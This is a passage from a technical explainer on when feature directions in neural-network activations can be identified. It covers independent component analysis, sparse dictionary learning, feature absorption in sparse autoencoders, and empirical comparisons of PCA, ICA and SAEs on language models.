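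For d = 768, there are roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁰ fourth cumulants, far more than the 3.1 million unknowns in a dictionary with 4,096 features. The covariance matrix has only about 295,000 distinct entries. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, but two results from algebraic geometry show that the solution is typically unique here. The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem gives the generic rank, which is the number of terms aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ needed to build a typical array of this kind. For d = 768, it is 19,022,177. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, prove that a typical array with fewer terms than the generic rank can be split into such terms in only one way. The fourth cumulants therefore determine the feature directions, unless the directions have special structure or some feature's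 own fourth cumulant is zero.

FOOBI (fourth-order-only blind identification) is an algorithm that uses this information. It arranges the fourth cumulants in a d² × d² matrix, which for independent features equals

Σᵢ kᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ,

where kᵢ is now the fourth cumulant of feature i and vᵢ lists the d² entries of aᵢaᵢᵀ. The eigenvectors of this matrix with non-zero eigenvalues span the same space as v₁ to vₙ, and their number reveals n. FOOBI then searches this space for matrices of rank one, which are the aᵢaᵢᵀ. The method can handle more features than dimensions because the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ may be linearly independent even when the vectors aᵢ are not. At d = 768, at most 295,296 such matrices can be independent, so FOOBI reaches its limit long before the generic rank.

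*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) describes another algorithm that assumes only that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. Like FOOBI, it estimates only the directions, so the feature values have to be computed with another method. FOOBI and JADE are both hard to apply to language models because they need all d⁴ fourth cumulants.

### How superposition hides non-Gaussian features

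Superposition also makes each feature's non-Gaussianity harder to see. Suppose 4,096 independent features have random directions of length one in 768 dimensions. Each is active on 1% of inputs, has Gaussian values when active and has variance one, so its excess kurtosis is 297. Let cᵢ = wᵀaᵢ be the weight of feature i in a projection along w. The projection's excess kurtosis is

297 × Σᵢ cᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ cᵢ²)².

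If w is the direction of feature 1, then c₁ = 1. The other 4,095 weights are small, with an average square of 1/768, but together they add 5.33 to the variance. They add only 0.02 to the sum of fourth powers. The excess kurtosis is therefore 297 × 1.02/6.33², or about 7.6. Along a random direction, no feature has a large weight, and the excess kurtosis is about 3 × 297/4,096, or 0.22.

| Number of features n | Excess kurtosis along a feature's direction | Excess kurtosis along a random direction |
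|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 33 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 7.6 | 0.22 |
| 16,384 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A histogram of one random projection of such data looks almost Gaussian, even though every feature is extremely sparse and the data determine all 4,096 directions. Near-Gaussian random projections are therefore weak evidence that activations are Gaussian. The excess kurtosis is still measurable. For Gaussian data, its standard error is √(24/N), or about 0.05 with 10,000 samples, so a value of 0.22 would be more than four standard errors from zero.

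A feature is also easier to notice on individual inputs than its diluted kurtosis suggests. Along the feature's direction, interference from the other features has a standard deviation of 2.3, while the feature itself has a standard deviation of 10 when active. About 1% of the projected values therefore come from a much wider distribution than the rest.

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested how well a Gaussian describes such interference. The simulations used up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 2 to 24 active at once and 40,000 trials per combination of settings. The error rates approached the Gaussian approximation's predictions as reading errors became rare.

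### How sparsity makes the feature values recoverable

Independence can identify A, but x = As still has many solutions s for a given activation vector x. Sparsity can determine which one produced x. Suppose at most K features are active on any input, and any 2K columns of A are linearly independent. Then two different sets of feature values this sparse cannot give the same x, because their difference would be a non-zero vector with at most 2K non-zero entries, and A cannot map such a vector to zero. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the linear independence condition holds for K up to 384.

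Knowing that the solution is unique does not make it easy to find. With 41 active features out of 4,096, which is the average number at p = 0.01, there are about 10⁹⁸ possible sets of active features. A stronger condition on A lets us avoid this search. A has the restricted isometry property if it nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector:

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for all s with at most 2K non-zero entries. If δ is less than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, then minimising ‖s‖₁ subject to As = x recovers every s with at most K non-zero entries exactly. This is a convex problem, which we can solve efficiently, and the solution changes only slightly if we add a little noise to x.

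The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three directions at 120 degrees have δ = 0.5 for K = 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But if only the first feature is active, with value t > 0, every solution has the form (t + c, c, c). The L1 norm, |t + c| + 2|c|, is smallest at c = 0, so the L1 method still finds the right answer.

Random dictionaries are very likely to have the restricted isometry property if d is larger than a constant times K log(n/K). *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to neural network activations. With n = 4,096 and K = 41, the formula gives 189, which is below d = 768, although this calculation omits the constant. Shi and colleagues stress that such a guarantee applies to a trained network only if its dictionary has the required property. Well-separated directions don't guarantee that property,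 since even the three directions at 120 degrees can cancel out.

A simple linear reading, which estimates each feature with a single dot product, needs more dimensions. To keep the errors small for every combination of K active features, d must grow almost as fast as K², and 41² is already 1,681. Vompa shows that a number of dimensions proportional to K log n is enough if we only ask for success with high probability, for random directions and a set of active features chosen in advance. For values between −1 and 1 and no noise, the sufficient condition is

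d ≥ (2K/ε²) log(2n/η),

where ε is the largest error allowed and η the probability of exceeding it. With d = 768, n = 4,096, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.01, this guarantees accurate readings for only 7 active features. The bound is conservative, so the real limit may be higher.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

All these recovery results assume that we know the dictionary A. Klindt and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where we have to learn the dictionary from the same activations. Sparsity can also make the dictionary unique, without assuming that the features are independent.

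*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries, and a practical way to retrieve them* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gives conditions of this kind. The argument is geometric. If K features are active, x lies in the K-dimensional subspace spanned by their directions. K + 1 samples rarely fall in the same K-dimensional subspace by chance, so with enough samples we can identify the subspaces that the features span. We can then find individual directions where these subspaces intersect. For example, if features 1 and 2 are sometimes active together, and features 1 and 3 at other times, the two planes intersect in the line through a₁.

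Hillar and Sommer (2011) extended this work in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* If any 2K columns of A are linearly independent and the samples include a sufficient variety of active sets, the dictionary and the feature values are both unique, apart from order and scale. Under these conditions, any algorithm that reproduces the data exactly with equally sparse codes and the same number of dictionary columns has found the true features. Like Comon's theorem, this guarantee does not provide a method for finding such a solution, and training a sparse autoencoder may not reach one.

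These theorems can require an enormous number of samples. K + 1 samples for every possible set of K active features comes to 25 million for n = 4,096 and K = 2, and about 10¹⁰⁰ for K = 41. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that square dictionaries (n = d) need far fewer when features are active at random and independently of one another. A number of samples proportional to d log d is then enough to make the dictionary unique with high probability, provided that p is below a fixed constant. For d = 768, d log d is about 5,100. If features are very rare, far fewer samples than this cannot be enough, because we need to see every feature at least once.

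Their proof considers one feature at a time, across all the samples. Every linear reading wᵀx is a combination of the features. A reading that combines two or more features is non-zero on noticeably more samples than a single feature is, because sparse features are rarely active on the same input. The sparsest readings are therefore the features themselves, as in the running example. This argument requires A to be square, because when n > d, every linear reading may mix several features, as in the plane.

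Spielman and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, ER-SpUD. It chooses r as one sample, or the sum of two, and solves the linear programme

minimise Σₜ |wᵀxₜ| subject to rᵀw = 1.

The constraint prevents the trivial answer w = 0. The algorithm repeats this with many choices of r and keeps the sparsest results. It recovers every feature with high probability, given on the order of d² log² d samples and at most about √d active features per input. For d = 768, that is roughly 26 million samples and 28 active features, ignoring constants. Algorithms of this type fail once the average number of active features exceeds about √(d log d), or 71 for d = 768. The dictionary may still be unique, but finding it requires another method.

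*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* proves a similar result for square dictionaries without assuming that the active features are random. If a fixed fraction of the features is zero in every sample, on the order of d samples can be enough. If only a fixed number of features are zero, this rises to the order of d³ samples. The samples must also be well spread over the subspaces that the features span.

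Sparse dictionary learning therefore relies on variety among the active sets, as ICA relies on independence. Features can still be identified when their values are strongly correlated while they are active together, as long as each also appears in other combinations. But if two features are only ever active together, the samples determine only the plane that contains their directions, because any two non-parallel directions in that plane describe the data with the same number of active features.

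## What if the features are dependent, dense or nonlinearly mixed?

If the features are dependent, dense or nonlinearly mixed, the distribution of x may no longer determine their directions, and a sparse method may return the wrong directions no matter how much data is available. The guarantees so far rely on independence or on varied active sets, and all of them assume linear mixing. A language model's features probably violate each of these assumptions to some degree, but some violations are harmless.

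### Non-Gaussian data with no preferred direction

Take two independent Gaussian variables with variance one, g = (g₁, g₂), and multiply both by the same random number r, which is 1 with probability 0.9 and 3 otherwise. The projection of x = r g onto any vector of length one has variance E[r²] = 1.8 and fourth moment 3E[r⁴] = 27. Its excess kurtosis is

27/1.8² − 3 ≈ 5.3

in every direction. The data are plainly non-Gaussian, yet rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, so no statistic of any order can single out a pair of axes. The coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, because a large value of one makes it more likely that r is 3 and that the other is large too.

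Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, point out that A is then determined only up to a rotation, just as with Gaussian features. (Dividing each activation vector by its length would remove r, but the resulting points would be spread evenly around a circle.)

A shared scale is less harmful if the features beneath it are non-Gaussian. With the same r, a projection that gives weight qᵢ to feature i has an excess kurtosis of

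5.33 + 2.78 Σ kᵢqᵢ⁴,

where kᵢ is the feature's excess kurtosis before scaling. For the running example, with kᵢ = 22, this is 66 along a feature and 36 halfway between the two, so the peaks stay where they were. For two uniform features, however, it is 2.0 along a feature and 3.7 halfway between. An algorithm that looks for the largest absolute kurtosis would find the features if there were no shared scale, but now it finds the mixture.

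### Weaker conditions than independence

Comon's theorem requires the joint cumulants of different features to be zero at every order. Mesters and Zwiernik show that a single order r above two is enough. A is identifiable if the features are uncorrelated with variance one, their joint cumulants of order r are all zero, and at most one feature has a zero r-th cumulant of its own. The features may still depend on each other through joint cumulants of other orders.

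Features with a shared scale do not meet this condition at order four, because E[s₁²s₂²] is too large. But if the variables beneath the scale are independent with mean zero, averages in which some feature appears an odd number of times, such as E[s₁³s₂], are still zero. Mesters and Zwiernik prove that this pattern also identifies A if the features' fourth moments are all different. The fourth moments must differ because rotating two features with the same symmetric distribution by 45 degrees produces variables that also fit the pattern. A method that checks only for the zeros cannot distinguish these variables from the features, but one that also compares their kurtosis can.

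Ribot and colleagues found how far this relaxation can go. They require only pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one feature does not change the expected value of any other:

E[sᵢ | sⱼ] = E[sᵢ] for all i ≠ j.

The variance of one feature may still depend on the value of another, as it does when they share a scale. A is provably identifiable for sufficiently general features of this kind. If the condition fails for even one pair of features, cumulants of any single order generally no longer identify A.

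The qualifier "sufficiently general" is needed because the example x = r g satisfies mean independence but has no identifiable axes. A uniform distribution on a square also satisfies mean independence, whether the square stands upright or on one corner, so we cannot use mean independence alone to determine which orientation is right. Under mean independence, the axes are identifiable if at most one feature has a zero third cumulant, or if all the fourth cumulants differ. In simulations by Ribot and colleagues, imposing full independence on features that were only mean independent could make the estimates worse.

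Another relaxation allows any dependence within groups of features, as long as the groups are independent. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) proves that, under further conditions, A is then determined up to a rotation within each group. If 768 features form 384 independent pairs, only 384 angles remain unknown, one per pair. These conditions exclude special cases, such as two pairs of features whose third cumulants keep the same zero pattern under a rotation that mixes all four features.

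| Assumption about the features | Extra condition | What can be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | At most one is Gaussian | Every direction |
| No joint cumulants at one order r above two | At most one has a zero r-th cumulant | Every direction |
| Independent apart from a shared scale | Fourth moments all differ | Every direction |
| Pairwise mean independent | At most one zero third cumulant, or fourth cumulants all differ | Every direction |
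| Independent groups | No special structure in the cumulants | The subspace of each group |
| Distribution unchanged by rotation | None | Only what the covariance determines |

All these results are for square dictionaries and uncorrelated features. Many features of text are correlated, and some imply others.

### When one feature implies another

Suppose a parent feature is active on 25% of inputs and a child feature on 5%, always together with the parent. For example, the parent could represent "animal" and the child "dog". Let the parent's direction a₁ and the child's direction a₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let each feature equal 1 when active. The activation vector is then zero on 75% of inputs, a₁ on 20% and a₁ + a₂ on 5%, so a₂ never appears alone.

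The true dictionary {a₁, a₂} reproduces these vectors exactly, with an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active entries per input. The dictionary {a₁, a₁ + a₂} is also exact, but it needs only one active entry when the child is present, so its average is 0.25. A method that minimises the number of active entries therefore chooses the wrong dictionary, however much data it has.

An L1 penalty leads to the same choice. If we rescale a₁ + a₂ to length one, its entry is √2 when active, and the average penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the true dictionary. The penalty can also be lower for the merged dictionary when the strengths of parent and child vary separately, even though both dictionaries then need two nonzero entries. If the parent has strength s₁ and the child a smaller strength s₂, the penalty is s₁ + s₂ for the true dictionary and s₁ + 0.41 s₂ for the merged one.

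This example violates the assumptions of both approaches. The features have a correlation of 0.40, so whitening does not make their directions perpendicular, as ICA assumes it will. Even mean independence fails, because the parent's expected value rises from 0.25 to 1 when the child is active. The active sets also lack the variety that dictionary learning needs, since the child never occurs without the parent.

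Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this failure "feature absorption" and reproduced it in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They used four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four hidden units on 100 million samples. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features (the child) could occur only with the common one (the parent), the child's unit learned the merged direction. The parent's unit kept the right direction but no longer activated when the child was present. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

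### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word as the parent feature, because they could check its correct value. They studied SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for its language model Gemma-2-2B. In one of these, a hidden unit seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", and another unit, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

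The "short" unit's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a supervised classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main unit's similarity. But the "short" unit activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the unit's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The unit had therefore absorbed information that the model uses to spell the word.

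Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other models. It was more common in SAEs with more hidden units or fewer active units per input. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main units are completely inactive and one other unit has by far the largest effect. The evidence comes mainly from one spelling task, but the toy example gives a reason to expect absorption wherever features form a hierarchy.

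Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different failure, in which the children's separate directions disappear and only a shared parent direction remains. In their model, each child's direction is v + αrᵢ, where v is common to the family and the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other. If k children are active, representing each one costs λk under a penalty of λ per active entry. Using v alone costs only λ in penalty but adds a squared error of α²k. The shared direction is cheaper when

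λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 when two children are active and 0.6 when six are. A penalty of 0.8 therefore preserves the children when two are active but merges them when six are.

In a simulated comparison of the two strategies' losses, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. Trained SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In SAEs for a language model with 160 million parameters, the balance between parent and child directions across families of nouns followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. The language model evidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues developed this measure after family size had dominated their preregistered measure, though they fixed the new one before testing it on unseen families.

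Changing the training objective can reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each must reconstruct the activations. The smallest dictionary may have room for the parent but not for its children, so the parent's unit has to stay active when a child is present. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a Matryoshka SAE recovered parents and children separately, whereas a standard SAE's parent units switched off when a child was active.

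This remedy relies on an assumption about hierarchy that does not follow from sparsity. Co-activation alone does not reliably identify which features are parents. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that a rule based on co-activation tends to make very frequent features the parents of many others, including unrelated ones.

### Correlated features that help each other

Correlations can also affect the dictionary itself, because a network may learn to place correlated features close together. The usual account of superposition treats the overlap between directions as a source of errors, which a network limits by spreading the directions out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap can instead improve accuracy. They studied autoencoders that compress n known features into a hidden layer x = A s and reconstruct them as

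ŝ = ReLU(AᵀA s + b).

Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of feature i is

‖aᵢ‖² sᵢ + Σⱼ (aᵢᵀaⱼ) sⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other features and measures their interference.

Suppose two words always occur together and the hidden layer has one dimension. If a₁ = a₂ = 1/√2 and the bias is zero, each word's reconstruction is ½s₁ + ½s₂, which is exactly right because s₁ = s₂. Half of each reconstruction comes from interference by the other word. The squared entries of A add up to 1, whereas giving each word its own direction of length one would require two dimensions and a total of 2.

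More generally, if the covariance matrix of the features has rank d or less, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly from d dimensions by projecting them onto their principal components. The squared entries of A then add up to d. They add up to about n if the model instead keeps n features apart with directions of about length one and relies on the ReLU to remove the interference. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours the PCA-like solution. A very narrow hidden layer also favours it.

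Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a ring, like those between months. The geometry the ReLU autoencoder learned depended on its number of hidden dimensions. With fewer than six, it arranged the features in a circle, as PCA does. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to suppress interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

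They then trained autoencoders on 1.6 million samples that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. The 12 months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

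These results come from small autoencoders whose inputs are lists of words. The clusters and circles resemble those in language models, which suggests but does not prove that the same mechanism operates there. If it does, the features are harder to find. Their values are correlated, which violates ICA's assumption of independence, and their directions are close together, which makes sparse codes harder to recover. PCA can find the plane that contains the months, but its two axes do not give the separate directions of the 12 words.

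### Dense features and features with several dimensions

Some variation in activations may be present on nearly every input and spread over many dimensions. If it is Gaussian, only its subspace is identifiable, as with any group of Gaussian features. A sparsity penalty can also remove most of this variation, even when the dictionary is perfect.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse this effect with a simple model. The activation vector on a passage of reasoning is

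h = a v₁ + b g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g represents the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning. g is Gaussian, with a total variance of one spread evenly over m other perpendicular directions. If the dictionary consists of the true directions, minimising the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and sets those smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero.

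The cue is a single large coordinate, so it survives. The coordinates of b g have a standard deviation of b/√m, so they fall below the threshold as m grows. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of what remains is at most

b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√m/(2b).

For a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared size. The exact figures for the Gaussian part are:

| Dimensions m | Share of squared size kept |
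|---|---|
| 25 | 42% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 400 | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.04% |

The cue and the Gaussian part start out equally large. The sparse code loses nearly all of the Gaussian part only because that part is spread across many directions.

Ma and colleagues then examined SAE features that respond much more to reasoning than to other text, a common criterion for "reasoning features". In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these candidates. For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote texts that activated them without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate them. No candidate met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The results fit the theory but don't show that the L1 effect is the cause, since cues and reasoning also occur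 together in the texts used to select the candidates.

A feature can also be sparse and still have no single direction. Prieto and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found the months arranged in a circle in language models. Suppose that 1% of tokens refer to a month, and that the 12 months are equally frequent and evenly spaced on a circle in some plane. On all other tokens, the component in this plane is zero. The excess kurtosis is then 1.5/0.01 − 3 = 147 in every direction of the plane. No cumulant below the twelfth depends on the direction, so practical ICA algorithms cannot find preferred axes in this plane.

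In partitioned ICA, the two coordinates form one group, and only the plane they span is identifiable. A sparse autoencoder with enough hidden units can instead use 12 directions, one for each month, so that each month needs one active unit instead of two. Both descriptions produce the same activation vectors, so we cannot determine from the distribution of x whether the network has 12 month features or one circular feature.

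### Nonlinear mixing

A simple departure from linear mixing is an interaction between two features:

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₁s₂b.

If s₁ and s₂ are 0 or 1, we can treat the product s₁s₂ as a third feature with direction b, which makes the mixing linear again. But this third feature is a child of both s₁ and s₂, so absorption occurs again. Whenever s₁ and s₂ are both 1, a single active entry with direction a₁ + a₂ + b can replace three.

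If the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function x = f(s), independence is not enough to identify the features, whatever their distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain a construction that Darmois published in 1952 and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised in 1999. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose we observe x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Define z as the probability, given x₁, that x₂ is smaller than its observed value. When x₁ = 0.5, for example, x₂ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so an observed value of 0.2 gives z = 0.4.

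Whatever the value of x₁, z is uniform between 0 and 1, so x₁ and z are independent. We can also stretch x₁ with an increasing function to make it uniform. The resulting pair has the same distribution as (s₁, s₂), even though x₁ is an equal mixture of the two. We could have started from any other mixture, so there are infinitely many false solutions. The true mixing here is linear, and ICA would recover it if we knew it was linear, but the solution is not unique if we allow any nonlinear function.

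The kinds of extra information that identify Gaussian features in linear mixtures can also restore identifiability here. One is the order of the data in time. If the features are independent of each other at every time lag, and each depends strongly enough on its own past, the false solutions generally fail because their components are dependent across time. Another is an observed variable that changes the features' distributions, such as a label for the segment each sample comes from. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for features whose log density in segment τ has the form bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_{τ,i} qᵢ(sᵢ). The log density of the data is then

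log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_{τ,i} qᵢ(sᵢ)] + log |det J(x)|,

where J contains the derivatives of the inverse of f. The last term is the difficult one, but it is the same in every segment. Subtracting the equation for one segment from the others removes it, along with the terms bᵢ. If there are more segments than features and the distributions vary enough between them, any two solutions must have functions qᵢ(sᵢ) that are linear mixtures of each other. Linear ICA can then separate these mixtures. The result is each qᵢ(sᵢ), which in simple cases is only the square of the feature.

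Another approach is to restrict the mixing function f, but some restrictions are too strong. For example, if the matrix of derivatives of f must be orthogonal everywhere, f can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which excludes all nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues also cite identifiability results for piecewise linear functions and for mixing in which each feature affects only a limited number of observed variables.

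For a language model, the document or its topic could serve as the segment label. But the proof by segments still requires the features to be independent within each segment, and a child feature that occurs only with its parent is not independent of it in any document where both vary.

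## What do PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders find in language models?

In language models, ICA and sparse autoencoders find many directions that people can interpret, while PCA seems to find them mainly among its first few dozen components. Comparing PCA with ICA is the most direct test of whether higher-order statistics help, because a full set of ICA coordinates differs from the rescaled principal components only by a rotation. If one set is easier to interpret, the rotation must be the reason.

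### The first comparison, in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with principal components, ICA components, random directions and single coordinates, using activation vectors from the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

To score a direction, GPT-4 first generated an explanation of it from five text fragments that strongly activated the direction. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activation on every token of ten more fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One SAE feature, which GPT-4 explained as a response to the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55. Another, for legal terms and court cases, scored 0.19.

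In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher on average than all the alternatives, and ICA came second. In layer 4, ICA scored about as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or that their effect on the model's output may explain them better than the text that activates them.

An SAE feature is active only above a threshold, while a PCA or ICA coordinate is almost never exactly zero. To check whether this difference made the comparison unfair, the researchers kept only the largest PCA or ICA coordinates on each input, matching the number of active SAE features. This closed only a small part of the gap. SAEs with fewer features than dimensions also scored well, so the advantage did not depend on an overcomplete dictionary.

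Among the SAE features, interpretability scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with variance, the criterion PCA uses. Their correlation with kurtosis was 0.24 according to the paper's text and 0.15 according to its table. Both figures are low, but interpretability still correlated more strongly with kurtosis than with variance.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested how precisely the directions isolate one behaviour. In their test sentences, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should continue with "Bob". A second version of each sentence has another name in place of "Bob". They ran a larger model, Pythia-410M, on both versions and copied feature values from the second run into the first, adding one feature at a time. They measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the second version.

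In layer 11, copying SAE features produced a given change in the predictions with fewer features and smaller edits than copying principal components did. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that the penalty was responsible. But SAEs with a stronger penalty reconstructed the activations less accurately, so copying their features could not bring the predictions as close to the target. The test did not include ICA.

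Because ICA converged slowly, the researchers also ran it on less data than the other methods, using about 4 million activation vectors compared with 5 to 50 million for the SAEs. For d = 512, 4 million is more than d² (262,000) but far less than d³ (134 million), so FastICA could have missed weakly non-Gaussian features.

Preliminary tests on a layer of 2,048 neurons in the same model used only about 65,000 vectors for ICA, or 32 per dimension. Neither PCA nor ICA scored better than single neurons in these tests. About the first 30 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the rest were no more interpretable than neurons. This may be because the variances of the first components differ enough to determine their directions, while those of later components are so close that PCA mixes their directions.

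### Getting ICA to converge

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that researchers underrated ICA because the standard software is slow and often fails to converge on language-model activations. They adapted FastICA to run on graphics processors and applied it to every layer of GPT-2 Small and of two models with about two billion parameters each, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

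They used one million activation vectors per layer, fewer than the 2023 comparison used for ICA, even though these models have more dimensions. A shortage of data therefore probably doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

Liu and Han first divide each activation vector by its length, so that a few tokens with enormous activations cannot dominate the fit. This does not change the dictionary, because

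x/‖x‖ = A (s/‖x‖).

It removes any scale that all the features share, but it can make independent features dependent because it divides them all by the same number.

The standard stopping rule requires every component to stop changing direction, so a few that keep oscillating can cause the whole layer to fail. If this happens, Liu and Han accept the layer when 95% of its components have settled, and mark the others as unstable. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the two changes had the following effect:

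| Activation vectors | Layers accepted, strict rule | Layers accepted with the 95% rule as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again. Some layers therefore have fewer components than dimensions.

### How non-Gaussian the directions are

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of activations along random directions, the directions of public SAE features, and ICA directions. It was close to zero along random directions in all three models, which can happen even when the features are very sparse. It was clearly higher along the SAE feature directions, even though SAE training does not explicitly maximise kurtosis, and highest along the ICA directions. This supports the idea that interpretable directions tend to be non-Gaussian.

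ICA's higher kurtosis does not show that its directions are closer to the true features than the SAEs' directions are. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, interference reduced the excess kurtosis along a true feature from 297 to 7.6, so a direction that mixes features but picks up less interference could have a higher kurtosis. ICA searches for directions with high kurtosis, so the result mainly confirms that the optimization worked.

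The kurtosis could also be an artefact of overfitting, since ICA can find a spurious peak by aligning a component with a single unusual sample. By the earlier rough estimate, such a peak has an excess kurtosis of about d²/N. With a million samples, this is 0.6 for GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) and 5.3 for Gemma (2,304 dimensions). For 50 components that Liu and Han picked at random from each model, the median was about 24 in GPT-2 Small, 17 in Gemma and 22 in Qwen. A single token is therefore unlikely to explain the kurtosis of most components.

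### What the ICA components respond to

Expert annotators tried to label these 150 components, some of which came from the models' token embeddings (the fixed vectors that represent tokens regardless of context). For each one, they read the texts with the strongest scores, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences that should or should not activate the component. A component labelled "gaming language" in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.16 on a similarly worded sentence about leaving before dinner.

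The annotators found a label for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of these labels. A second expert tested the 127 on new pairs of sentences and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. The expert often made a label more specific, for example by narrowing "scientific research, citation" to the full stop after a title in a reference list.

The failures were concentrated among the components closest to Gaussian. Nine of the 150 had an excess kurtosis between 0 and 1.5. The annotators could not explain five of these, had low confidence in three, and had high confidence in one. They had high confidence in 126 of the other 141. The theory predicts this, because ICA cannot distinguish particular directions within a Gaussian part of the data. But the annotators' software displayed each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced their judgement.

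The audit has other weaknesses. It covered only ICA components that had converged, so we don't know how many principal components, SAE features or random directions the same experts could have labelled. The second expert saw the first expert's label before designing the tests, so their interpretations were not independent. A label can also fit a component's strongest activations without explaining the weaker ones.

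The annotators classed many of the components as responding to simple patterns in the text: 54 to particular words, 33 to short phrases and 11 to surface features such as an initial letter. To measure how much context a component needs, Liu and Han took texts that activated it strongly and cut them down to the last token. They then restored the preceding tokens one at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models.

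For example, a GPT-2 component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only that token. A Gemma component that responds when the text refers back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needs 8.6 tokens on average. Looking for the highest kurtosis therefore tends to favour features of individual tokens over features of context. This may also be why Cunningham and colleagues found that kurtosis correlates with interpretability, since a feature that responds to one word is easy to explain from a few short fragments.

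ICA does find some features that depend on context. Liu and Han tested GPT-2 Small on a paragraph that uses the word "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverside. All four have the same embedding, but their strongest components differ in later layers. The first riverside "bank", which follows "sitting on the grassy", activates components for water, places and sitting. The second still activates financial components, because the words that show it is a riverside come after it and the model has not yet processed them.

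### Probing and ablation tests

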